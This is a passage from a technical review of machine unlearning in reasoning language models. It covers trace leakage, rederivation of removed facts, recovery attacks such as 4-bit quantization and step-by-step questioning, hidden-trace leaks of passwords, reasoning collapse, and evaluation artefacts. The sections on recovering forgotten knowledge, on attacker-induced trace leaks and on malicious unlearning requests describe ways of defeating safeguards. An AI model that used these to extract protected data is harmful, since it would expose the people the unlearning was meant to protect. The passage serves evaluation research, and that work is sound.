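The claim that the text came from the weights is strong for invented authors. Li, Fan and Zhuang suggest that the trace may just echo a training template, since the unlearning loss never touched it. Even then, a template that includes Okonkwo's date of birth must be stored in the weights, because the prompt doesn't contain the date. The claim is weaker for real facts, which a model can sometimes guess or infer, though stored knowledge still seems to be the main source. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded, but only 5–15% of those they hadn't.

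The audit undermines the use of the gap as a measure of hidden memory. Swapping one line of text left the weights unchanged but moved recall by 0.23 in one direction on one seed and by 0.32 in the other direction on the next, so the measurement can't be read as a property of the weights.

The gap also depends on training. It was positive only in models that had learned to restate the biography in the trace. When the training traces were empty, the gap was negative. When they were all the same bland sentence, answer recall was still 1.00 at the only stage of unlearning tested, which left no room for a gap. R-TOFU also trains models to state the facts in their traces, so the same worry applies to its scores. Such training can't explain every leak, though. In the earlier test on real public figures, the traces still revealed many facts, even though nobody had fine-tuned the models on traces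 that stated them.

These results don't show that the weights no longer stored the information, and on the second seed the weights clearly still did. The audit also doesn't establish why the swap matters, because a fixed line differs from the model's own trace in length, style and content at once. It covers 60 invented authors and one method, which cut accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions from 72% to 47%. Nobody has yet run the same swaps on R²MU or Reasoned IDK, which train on the trace itself.

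A clean trace doesn't reliably show that knowledge has been removed, either. Maccoby and Wang's method cuts the trace at the first leaking sentence and steers the model toward a refusal. It achieves near-perfect trace forgetting without changing any weights, so they still hold everything the model learned.

### Swapping the trace and scoring each token

Li, Fan and Zhuang recommend that evaluators run every test a second time with a fixed trace, which takes one extra pass per question. If fixing the trace changes recall by about as much as the gap, the gap reflects the decoding context and isn't evidence about the weights.

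They pair this with a score that doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. The experimenter supplies the question $q$, a fixed trace $r$ and the first six words $h$, then feeds in the rest of the canary, $c_1, \dots, c_n$, one token at a time:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid q, r, h, c_{<t})$$

A simpler version counts how often the correct token is the model's top choice. On the first seed this was 96% with either fixed line and 90% with an empty trace, although the model had reproduced only 37% and 20% of the canaries in full. These figures are compatible because one wrong token spoils an exact match. If errors were independent, a model with 96% accuracy per token would get every token of a 20-token continuation right about 44% of the time.

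A high token score doesn't prove memory either. Much of any sentence is predictable from its grammar, and the audit has no baseline, such as the score for the same canary under another author's name. The score from a model never trained on the authors would be an even better baseline.

A positive result from this check is more informative than a negative one. If any fixed trace makes the model output the canary, the weights still hold it. If none does, the canary may be gone, or another prompt may still elicit it. Relearning, which some researchers have tried on models that read images, is a harder test because it briefly retrains the weights.

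### Do traces reflect what a model believes?

Unlearning is one way to test separately whether a trace shows what the weights hold. In most earlier tests, researchers edited the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object that a model can restore the missing information from its weights. They propose removing the information from the weights instead, to measure what they call parametric faithfulness, which is whether the written steps match the knowledge the model uses when it answers without writing anything.

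Tutek and colleagues take multiple-choice questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. They split the reasoning into sentences, unlearn one sentence at a time with NPO, and ask the question again without reasoning. If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, they count the whole chain as faithful. On Llama-3-8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, this happened for 29% to 44% of questions, depending on the dataset. They treat this share as a lower bound, because the model might reach the same answer another way, or the unlearning might miss its target.

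But unlearning can also change an answer just by disturbing the model. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with two controls. In one, they unlearned an irrelevant sentence from another question, and in the other, they unlearned the right sentence with its words shuffled. In one example, the model had correctly picked eyeglasses as an object that refracts light, but it changed its answer after unlearning a sentence about how long things take to decompose.

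On the 8-billion-parameter model, unlearning the real steps changed 36.3% of answers, while unlearning irrelevant steps changed 22.1% and shuffled steps 24.7%. Only about 12 to 14 points of the 36.3% can therefore be attributed to the content of the reasoning. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the three figures were 22.8%, 20.9% and 20.4%, and on one of the four datasets the irrelevant steps changed more answers than the real ones. Longer chains scored higher, but so did their controls, as expected when each extra step is another chance for the answer to change.

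This makes it hard to keep treating the raw score as a lower bound. The subtraction is also imperfect, because a model can partly reconstruct a shuffled sentence and some sentences disturb the weights more than others. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, which would make their reasoning look less faithful than it is, but they didn't test this. For the smaller model, the results modestly support the idea that written steps draw on the knowledge behind the answer, but they don't justify reading any particular trace as a record of what the weights contain.

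### When users never see the trace

Some providers encrypt their models' traces or show users only a summary. Hiding a trace leaves the weights unchanged, so it is no reason to ignore leaks in the trace when the goal of unlearning is removal. When the goal is suppression, there is some case for judging unlearning by the answers alone, because a leak in a trace nobody can read arguably does no harm.

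Even if the goal is only to suppress information, hiding the trace is not fully reliable. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes confuse the trace with the answer and include private details in the answer, and that an attacker's instructions can cause this leak. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a protected password in its answers, but often did in the trace summaries that its API returned. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered passwords and private keys from hidden reasoning in logs that users had posted publicly.

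Telling a model to keep personal data out of its trace doesn't seem to help much. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four model families and found protected information in the trace alone in 3% to 49% of complete replies. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the trace made no significant difference. Qwen3 8B leaked protected information in 55% of its answers with reasoning off and 42% with reasoning on, but with reasoning on, 65% of replies leaked it in either the answer or the trace.

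These experiments concern secrets that models were supposed to protect, not facts that someone had tried to unlearn, so they don't show how often an unlearned fact would leak from a hidden trace. The objection hardly applies to the open models used in most unlearning tests, because anyone who runs the model can read the trace.

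## Working out a removed fact from facts that remain

Suppose a developer makes a reasoning model unlearn Carmen's genre, but the model then writes that her novels are all set during old wars, so she must write historical fiction. The unlearning may have failed, leaving the genre in the weights. Or it may have removed the genre, and the model inferred it again from the plots, which is rederivation. Better unlearning of the same forget set would help only in the first case, because in the second the weights have nothing left about the genre to remove.

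The trace alone can't show whether the unlearned model inferred the genre or recalled it, because a model can present a recalled fact as a deduction. Comparing it with a second model that was trained on the plots but never on the genre can distinguish the two. The second model has to infer or guess the genre, so the rate at which it names the genre gives a baseline. If the unlearned model names the genre much more often, it probably still retains that fact.

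### Deductive closure and deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use logic to describe the problem in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts a model knows before unlearning and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules for deducing facts from other facts. The deductive closure $\Omega(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{R})$ contains the facts in $\mathcal{K}$ and everything that can be deduced from them using $\mathcal{R}$. It can be computed by starting with $\mathcal{K}$, applying every rule, adding the results to the set, and repeating until no new facts appear.

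If unlearning removes the facts $U$, it has deeply unlearned a target fact $k$ when

$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U,\ \mathcal{R})$$

so the target must not follow from what is left. Unlearning is superficial if it removes the target but the remaining facts still imply it. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of removals that achieves deep unlearning with nothing to spare, because leaving any one of its facts in place would make the target deducible again.

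Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented family in which the target is that Camila's child is Wyatt. Here is a slightly larger version of it, with four facts:

- T: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- F: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- H: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- W: Xavier's wife is Camila.

There are two rules. If a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child. If a woman is a man's wife, he is her husband.

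Removing T alone is superficial, since F and H imply it. Removing T and H doesn't work, because W implies H. Removing T and F works, because the remaining facts about the marriage don't imply anything about children. Removing T, H and W also works. Both sets are minimal, although one is larger, because neither contains a fact that could safely stay.

Wu and colleagues score a method by recall and accuracy. Recall compares the removed facts with each minimal set $U^*$ and takes the best match:

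$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that best-matching set that the model still knows. For the family, the scores are:

| Facts removed | Is T still deducible? | Recall | Accuracy | Supporting facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Yes | 0.50 | 1 | None |
| T, H | Yes | 0.67 | 1 | Half of the marriage |
| T, F | No | 1 | 1 | Who Wyatt's father is |
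| T, H, W | No | 1 | 1 | The whole marriage |
| All four | No | 1 | 0 | Everything |

Recall reaches 1 exactly when the target can no longer be deduced. Any lower score is a failure, so Camila is no better protected at 0.67 in the second row than at 0.50 in the first. Removing the supporting facts doesn't lower the accuracy score, which stays at 1 even though the model loses either the fact about Xavier's son or the one about his wife.

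The first rule doesn't always hold, since Xavier could have had Wyatt with someone else. Whether a fact has been deeply unlearned always depends on the chosen rules, and these rules treat a likely inference as certain.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models on these facts: GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b, none of which is a reasoning model. They then tried to unlearn 55 relationships, one at a time. Unlearning some of these relationships meant removing more than ten facts.

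The four methods tested were gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the target until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Who's Harry Potter uses a similar overfitted copy to adjust the probability of each next word instead of the weights.

Gradient ascent could remove just the target fact with little loss of accuracy. Deep unlearning was much harder, and no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest. Its average recall was 0.75 when accuracy was held to at least 0.8, and its average accuracy was 0.77 when recall was held to at least 0.8. On Llama3-8b, the two figures were 0.73 and 0.72. Most of the lost accuracy was on other family relationships, while accuracy on biographical facts stayed above 0.8 on both Llama models.

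These results probably overstate how well the methods work, because the target can still be deduced at a recall of 0.8. They may also understate performance slightly, because finding the best-matching minimal set can be computationally intractable, so the experimenters searched a random sample of sets and may have missed better matches. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the benchmark that scores success at deep unlearning separately.

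The experimenters asked each of the four models about single facts, such as who Xavier is to Wyatt, and a program applied the rules to the answers, so the models didn't have to deduce anything themselves. The scores therefore measure what someone could work out by questioning the model, not whether the model would work it out unprompted.

### Questions that go through a removed fact

Qian and colleagues asked the model itself indirect questions. They built 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of Wikidata facts, with 500 for each of six inference patterns. They also built a smaller set from the Harry Potter books. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B with six unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, task vectors, and the newer PALU and attention shifting. PALU flattens the probabilities of the model's most likely next words where a sensitive answer begins. Attention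 shifting lowers the model's attention to important words in the forget set.

Their "forget quality" is not TOFU's p-value. It is the percentage of the model's original accuracy that unlearning took away, so 100 means it lost everything and a negative number means it improved. These are the scores for three of the methods on the Llama model:

| Pattern | What the question requires | Gradient ascent | NPO | Attention shifting |
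|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Recalling one fact | 72.0 | 71.9 | 5.8 |
| Chain | Going from a man's country to its continent | 82.8 | 60.6 | −16.3 |
| Rule and case | Going from the job of all Quidditch Seekers to Harry's | 76.7 | 63.0 | −54.8 |
| Alias | Applying a fact about someone under another name | 69.1 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| Shared property | Saying what Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common | 74.7 | 44.3 | 72.5 |
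| Elimination | Naming the minister if it isn't Scrimgeour | 33.3 | 31.4 | 71.0 |
| Denied consequence | Concluding that someone who won't learn magic isn't a student | 88.6 | 26.8 | −43.9 |

An evaluator who asked only direct and chain questions would think NPO had worked fairly well and would miss how much survived under elimination. No pattern was hardest for every method. Elimination was among the hardest for gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors on all three models, but attention shifting handled it better than it handled most other patterns.

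Much of this isn't rederivation. The chain example asks for the continent of Louis Joseph's country of citizenship without mentioning France. If his French citizenship is the removed fact, a model that answers "Europe" may be using it as an intermediate step, which would mean the model never lost it. Deep unlearning concerns the reverse direction, where other facts lead to the removed one. Some patterns are also weak tests of memory. The printed example of a denied consequence states the rule that all of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and adds that a certain person won't, so even a reader who has never heard of Dumbledore can conclude that this person isn't his student.

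The recovery tests try three ways to recover answers that the unlearned model no longer gives. One samples five answers instead of taking the most likely one, and counts a success if any is right. Another repeats key words from the question. The last stores the weights at 4-bit precision, which can round away the small changes that unlearning made. Reduced precision alone recovered the answers to 85.7% of direct questions and 88.5% of indirect ones from the Llama model after gradient ascent. PALU resisted recovery best on that model, with at most 12.9% of answers recovered, but on Qwen3-14B between 41% and 62% were recovered after PALU.

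Indirect questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of the 54 comparisons, often by a few points. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning blocks direct recall while leaving a deeper network of related knowledge intact. Guessing could account for part of the difference, since five tries at naming a continent will often succeed. The experiment can't rule this out because it lacks a comparison model that never knew the facts.

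An earlier attack put the steps in the questions. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack*, Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate direct, indirect and implied questions that approach a forgotten topic in stages. The attack needs no access to the weights, and they ran it against four unlearning techniques on two language models. On a Llama model unlearned with Who's Harry Potter, 62.5% of the questions retrieved facts it was supposed to have forgotten, while 50% exposed suppression of knowledge it was supposed to keep. These are percentages of questions, not facts, so a few badly hidden facts could account for many of the successes. Sinha and colleagues interpret the result as hidden knowledge resurfacing, which again would mean that unlearning had failed to remove it.

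### Severing the supporting facts

If retained facts imply the target fact, a developer can unlearn some of them too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, DUMIC, for choosing which ones, and it works with any of the standard losses.

1. *Search.* The program starts from the subject of the target fact and asks the model what it knows about it. It collects the people and things in the reply, adds others that it reads out of the model's middle layers, and asks how each is connected to the subject. It then repeats this from each new name until it reaches the object of the target.
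2. *Select.* A second language model checks whether the facts along each path really imply the target. The program discards paths that fail, along with facts that the model doesn't hold confidently.
3. *Sever.* The program chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining path, where the cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. This is a minimum cut, a standard problem on graphs.

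In the family above, if the model's confidence in each supporting fact were 0.9, the total confidence of the removed facts would be 0.9 for removing F and 1.8 for removing the marriage, so DUMIC would remove F. This choice does not depend on how much anyone needs a fact, so DUMIC would remove an important fact held with slightly lower confidence before a trivial one held with high confidence.

The experimenters chose 100 Harry Potter facts with many supporting paths and unlearned them from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, which are larger than most models in this field's tests. They compared removing the targets alone, the targets plus DUMIC's cut, and the targets plus every supporting fact found. A path scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any fact on it wrong, and otherwise scores by how far confidence in its weakest fact has fallen. The results with NPO were:

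| Model | Facts unlearned | Size of forget set | Path score | Nearby facts answered as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.794 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cut | 236 | 0.926 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support | 616 | 0.965 | 0.647 |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets only | 100 | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets and cut | 232 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
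| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets and all support | 639 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The Gemma model with the perfect path score also scored zero on a reasoning test. The path score can't distinguish a cut path from a broken model, so the column on nearby facts is essential. In that column, cutting the path does clearly better than removing everything, although on Qwen it still changed the answers to more than a fifth of the nearby facts.

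Some of DUMIC's advantage comes from training on more examples. Expanding the targets-only forget set to 236 examples raised Qwen's path score with NPO from 0.794 to 0.893, about three quarters of DUMIC's gain in the table. Across five unlearning methods, DUMIC's lead over forget sets of equal size ranged from 0.033 to 0.167, but with all five it did more damage to nearby facts.

Breaking the paths also gets harder with more targets. On Qwen, the average path score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of the paths to the later targets, and a cut can only break paths that the search has found. With 100 targets, the search found at least one valid path for 96% of targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, but searching a reference graph built from the books found more paths for both models.

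### Must a developer remove harmless facts?

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* argues that unlearning should remove the knowledge that supports a fact as well as the fact itself. On this view, a model hasn't really forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano if it still knows that the mountain has a crater and that volcanoes make craters. This is persuasive for private facts, because it makes little difference to Camila whether a stranger reads her child's name or deduces it.

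Comparison with a retrained model, however, gives a reason to keep F. As with Carmen's genre, a model retrained without T could still infer it, so also removing F would make the unlearned model less like the retrained one. Deep unlearning is a form of suppression, in the sense used in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, that works by deleting other information. That information may be true and useful, and it may belong to people who never asked for deletion. FaithUn, a 2025 benchmark that Qian and colleagues compare with theirs, sets an intermediate standard, under which a model should lose the target along with its paraphrases and indirect versions but keep unrelated facts that have the same answer.

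Whether deleting supporting facts helps depends on whom the developer is trying to stop. A determined person can collect F and H from the model and do the deduction by hand, or look up any fact that is public. Against that person, deleting a supporting fact protects the target only if the fact is hard to find elsewhere. This favours removing private details about Camila's family and counts against removing facts about craters and volcanoes. Removing public facts might still help against a casual user who asks one question and reads the reply, but an output filter would do the same thing more easily.

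Better inference makes the demanding view more expensive. Adding a rule to $\mathcal{R}$ can only enlarge the closure, so a removal that was deep under the old rules may be superficial under the new ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* builds this into its definition. It replaces the fixed rules with a judge $f$, which scores how strongly the retained knowledge $\mathcal{G}$ supports the target $e$, and requires

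$$f(\mathcal{G}, e) \le \gamma$$

for some chosen limit $\gamma$. The knowledge is a graph of facts, each with the model's confidence in it, and the judge is a strong language model or a human expert. The same unlearned weights can therefore pass with one judge and fail with a cleverer one. A good judge can also combine weak clues. That someone attends board meetings and signs executive decisions doesn't prove that she runs the company, but it raises the odds, and the experiments found that even related facts which a model held with low confidence could substantially undermine unlearning.

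A developer who promised that nobody could ever infer a fact would have to keep deleting as judges improved. It seems easier to defend a promise that the fact will be no easier to infer than it would be from a model retrained without it. Someone could still deduce the fact about Camila, and a developer who made this promise should tell her so.

### Rederivation in models trained to reason

None of these studies separately measures whether a reasoning model can rederive a removed fact. Wu and colleagues use a program to make the deductions, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses a separate judge. DUMIC's path score uses multiple-choice questions to measure the model's confidence in supporting facts, not whether the model can combine them. Qian and colleagues test Qwen3, which can write a reasoning trace before it answers, but they compare methods and question types rather than the same model with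 reasoning on and off. Yoon and colleagues do use a reasoning model in R-TOFU, but their judge's single rating does not separate retained answers from reconstructed ones.

The closest evidence is the earlier finding in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that reasoning recovers far more of the facts a model has encoded than of those it hasn't. But the missing facts in that study were ordinary gaps in knowledge. Inference should be much easier when a fact has been removed but others that imply it remain.

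The invented families could be used to test directly whether a reasoning model still remembers an unlearned fact or works it out from others. An experimenter could fine-tune one model on all 700 facts and then unlearn a target fact, fine-tune a second on the same facts without the target, and ask both about the target with reasoning on and off. The second model's answers would show how often reasoning recovers the target from the remaining facts, and the difference in accuracy between the two models would estimate how much the first had failed to forget.

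## Damage to reasoning ability

Unlearning can damage a reasoning model in two ways. After unlearning Carmen's genre, a model may get worse at unrelated problems, such as algebra. Or it may solve algebra problems as well as before but suffer reasoning collapse when asked about Carmen, which means it writes a trace that repeats itself, makes no sense or never ends. A mathematics test can't detect reasoning collapse that happens only on questions about Carmen, and some tests of forgetting count it as success.

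### Scores on unrelated problems

Wang and colleagues unlearned the hazardous biology knowledge covered by WMDP from two reasoning models and tested them on three unrelated benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 has 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, NPO reduced all three scores to zero, while RMU cut the average from 65.7% to 48.9%. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, RMU lowered the average only from 52.7% to 49.5%. Most of that drop came from AIME, where it amounts to about two problems, so it may be due to chance rather than real harm to the model's reasoning. The larger model's loss under RMU is much less likely to be due to chance, since its MATH-500 score alone fell by 21 points, or more than 100 problems.

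Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different forget set, drawn from the safety dataset STAR-1. RMU cut the larger model's average to 47.0% and left the smaller one's at 51.5%. The two models differ in family as well as size, so these results don't show that larger models are more fragile. The pattern would not have shown up on a general-knowledge test. In the WMDP experiment, RMU lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by seven points and the larger one's by five, although the larger model lost far more of its reasoning ability.

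Random guessing on GPQA Diamond would score about 25%, so a model that scores zero after NPO has probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program can read. In *CiPO*, Li and colleagues saw a similar breakdown when they tried to make an 8-billion-parameter model forget facts about public figures. After gradient ascent or NPO, the model no longer wrote a reasoning segment, and NPO cut its accuracy on the people it should have remembered from 79% to 23%.

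Their R-TOFU results look even worse but are harder to interpret. They started from their replacement model, which had kept its abilities, yet its GSM8K score fell to zero after NPO and after all three refusal methods, on every forget set. The MMLU scores were all 23–24%, about the same as for the damaged model that Yoon and colleagues released. Such different objectives seem unlikely to do such similar damage, so the cause may be something the experiments shared, such as their training settings.

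Malicious unlearning requests can also make a reasoning model give wrong answers with convincing but misleading reasoning traces, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*.

### How R²MU extends RMU

RMU uses biology papers as its forget texts and Wikipedia articles as its retain texts, and neither contains reasoning traces. R²MU therefore adds one loss term to disrupt traces about the forgotten topic and another to protect traces about mathematics.

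To get traces about the forgotten topic, the program splits each forget-set text $x$ into $N$ equal segments, puts a cue such as the opening think tag before each segment, and lets the model respond. This produces traces $r_1, \dots, r_N$. The *unthinking loss* then treats these traces as RMU treats the text itself:

$$\ell_{\text{unthink}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|M_\theta(r_i) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2\right]$$

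The symbols mean the same as in RMU's loss.

The protective term uses LIMO, a set of mathematics problems with worked traces from DeepSeek-R1. It keeps the activations on those traces close to the ones in the original model, $M_0$:

$$\ell_{\text{CoT}} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D_{\text{CoT}}}\|M_\theta(r) - M_0(r)\|^2$$

The full objective adds both terms to RMU:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{RMU}}(D_f, D_r) + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{unthink}}(D_f) + \beta\,\ell_{\text{CoT}}(D_{\text{CoT}})$$

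Here $\ell_{\text{RMU}}$ already contains RMU's own forget and retain terms. A higher $\alpha$ disrupts traces about the forgotten topic more strongly, and a higher $\beta$ preserves the mathematics traces more strongly.

### What each term does

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of R²MU without the mathematics term, which separates the effects of the two additions. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the share of traces that leak on WMDP:

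| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average | MMLU | Leaking traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Before unlearning | 33.3 | 86.0 | 38.9 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama 8B | RMU | 26.0 | 86.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 19.7 |
| Llama 8B | R²MU without mathematics term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 8B | R²MU | 33.3 | 84.2 | 40.4 | 52.6 | 46.4 | 1.0 |
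| Qwen 14B | Before unlearning | 53.3 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen 14B | RMU | 33.3 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 14B | R²MU without mathematics term | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 16.9 | 68.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | R²MU | 50.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 | 63.0 | 68.4 | 0.0 |

The unthinking loss removes nearly all the measured leakage, but used alone it also reduces the smaller model's average reasoning score to zero. Adding the mathematics term raises that average to 52.6% and leaves the leakage rate unchanged at 1.02%.

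Both versions included RMU's Wikipedia term, so protecting ordinary prose isn't enough to protect reasoning. This is probably because reasoning traces about viruses and algebra share much of their language, including the "wait" and "but" that reasoning models use when they reconsider. Disrupting that language in one subject would then disrupt it in others. MMLU scores hardly change, perhaps because answering a short knowledge question doesn't require a long trace.

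The results depend heavily on the weights of the two terms, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. On the smaller model, MATH-500 accuracy was 40.0% with $\beta = 0.25$ but 84.2% with $\beta = 1$. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 reduced leakage to nearly zero, but very high values sharply reduced MATH-500 accuracy. Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1.

The protection seems to extend beyond mathematics, since scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, also recovered. But it may not extend to all reasoning. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran R²MU in *GUARD*, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Its average across BIG-Bench Hard, MATH-500 and GPQA fell from 0.48 to 0.39.

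These figures may be unreliable, however. Yan and colleagues report identical R²MU scores on all three tests for two different forget sets, which two separately trained models would be unlikely to produce. They also report a MATH-500 score of only 55% before unlearning, while Wang and colleagues measured 86% for the same kind of model.

### Can removing facts improve reasoning?

R²MU's best results leave reasoning ability roughly unchanged. *Digital Metabolism* (Peng, Fang and Sun, 2026) proposes that facts and reasoning compete for space in a model's weights, and that removing facts can therefore improve reasoning.

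They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, by making it forget which countries 15 cities belong to. Training rewarded the right answer when the prompt contained it and penalised that answer when the prompt didn't. It also made the fact harder for a linear probe to read from one of the model's later layers. Recall without the answer in the prompt fell from 100% to zero, and the probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, the chance level for 15 options.

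The evidence for better reasoning consists of sample answers to two GSM8K problems. The unlearned model set out its work under headings such as "Step 1", while the original model wrote ordinary sentences. The original model solved both problems correctly, but the printed excerpts from the unlearned model stop before its final answers. Peng and colleagues report no overall GSM8K score. They acknowledge that the new format might be a side effect of the term that kept the model's outputs close to the original model's.

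They also offer a mathematical argument. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the loss on recalling facts and $g_R$ the gradient of the loss on reasoning, and suppose the cosine of the angle between them is at most $\delta$ in size. One training step of size $\eta$ along $g_F$ then changes the reasoning loss by

$$|\Delta L_R| \le \eta\,\delta\,\|g_F\|\,\|g_R\| + O(\eta^2)$$

If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, $\delta$ is close to zero and a small step barely affects reasoning. This would explain why removing facts might be harmless, but not why it would help. Peng and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.11 between the gradients for recalling facts and for answering from supplied text, but they didn't measure it for mathematics.

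This evidence is too thin to support the claim, and small improvements elsewhere add little. The 8-billion-parameter model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 38.9% to 40.4% after R²MU, a difference of three questions. A better test would compare full GSM8K scores with those of a model that had the same training without the forgetting terms.

### Collapse on the forgotten topic

Maccoby and Wang applied R²MU to the 8-billion-parameter model that Yoon and colleagues had fine-tuned on R-TOFU, then asked it about the forgotten authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each final answer as a leak, an invented answer, a refusal or a collapse. The model collapsed on 38 of 40 prompts (95%) with the smallest forget set, all 200 with the middle one and 397 of 400 (99.3%) with the largest. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with the largest forget set, 90.7% of the answers that didn't leak were collapses.

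The judge assigned these labels from the answer, not the trace, and an empty answer counted as a collapse. A coherent trace that reached the length limit before its closing tag would therefore also count as a collapse. But the traces that Maccoby and Wang print are plainly incoherent. One, for a question about an author's award, consists of more than 1,500 fragments of punctuation.

Yan and colleagues found much the same with a different measure. They scored response quality from 0 to 1, giving 0 to outputs with missing tags, heavy repetition or gibberish and having a language model rate the rest. After unlearning with R²MU, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.02–0.03 and a 14-billion-parameter one scored 0.17–0.30. Both had scored at least 0.97 before unlearning. Models that read images can also collapse. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025)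 reports that such models repeated "wait" after unlearning with R²MU.

Other methods caused collapse less often than their reported rates suggest, because Maccoby and Wang calculate the rates only from answers that didn't leak. Gradient ascent's rate with the smallest forget set was 46.7%, but this represents 7 of the 15 answers that didn't leak, out of 40 in total. Reasoned IDK's highest rate, 48.4% with the middle set, corresponds to about 31 of 200 prompts.

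A model whose reasoning has collapsed can still score highly for forgetting. R-TOFU's step-matching measures give higher forgetting scores to traces that differ more from the reference, so a trace containing only full stops scores well. With the largest forget set, R²MU's traces scored higher on 385 of 400 prompts than those of Maccoby and Wang's own method, which refuses coherently. Neither method's traces contained the forgotten facts.

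Gibberish keeps Carmen's genre private, but a model retrained without the removed data wouldn't produce it. Users can also tell from the gibberish which subjects the developer removed, and a reasoning trace that never ends wastes computing time.

### Whether the two papers conflict

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model reasons almost as well on mathematics and science problems after R²MU as before. In Maccoby and Wang's tests, it collapses nearly every time on questions about authors it was made to forget. The same model could produce both results, since the tests use different kinds of questions.

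Wang and colleagues' results also suggest collapse on the forgotten topic. Their sample traces are incoherent, which their leakage scale counts as success. The leakage rates, 1.02% and zero, are also suspiciously low. The scale counts lucky guesses as leaks, so almost none of the traces can have argued coherently for an option. A model that always refused could also reach those rates, but R²MU doesn't train the model to refuse, so incoherent text is the more likely explanation.

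The unthinking loss therefore probably causes the collapse, and the mathematics term keeps it from spreading to other subjects. Without that term, the 8-billion-parameter model failed even on unrelated problems.

One real difference remains. In Maccoby and Wang's experiments, R²MU also did considerable damage on questions that the model should still have answered, and utility fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585. There are several possible reasons:

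- *Tuning.* They used the settings that Wang and colleagues had reported as best in their own experiments and didn't tune R²MU again for R-TOFU.
- *Data.* Biology papers are very different from mathematics problems and much of Wikipedia. R-TOFU's forgotten and retained authors have similar biographies, so disrupting one group without the other is probably harder.
- *The starting model.* The released R-TOFU model had already lost its mathematical ability before any unlearning, so the mathematics term had little to protect.

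Li and colleagues' run at least partly supports the last explanation. Starting from their sounder model, R²MU kept GSM8K accuracy at 49% to 57%, compared with 62% before unlearning. But trace forgetting was only 0.45 to 0.57, while Yan and colleagues' run on a model of the same size reached 0.88 to 0.94. Collapsed traces score close to the top of this scale, so the model in Li and colleagues' run probably collapsed much less often.

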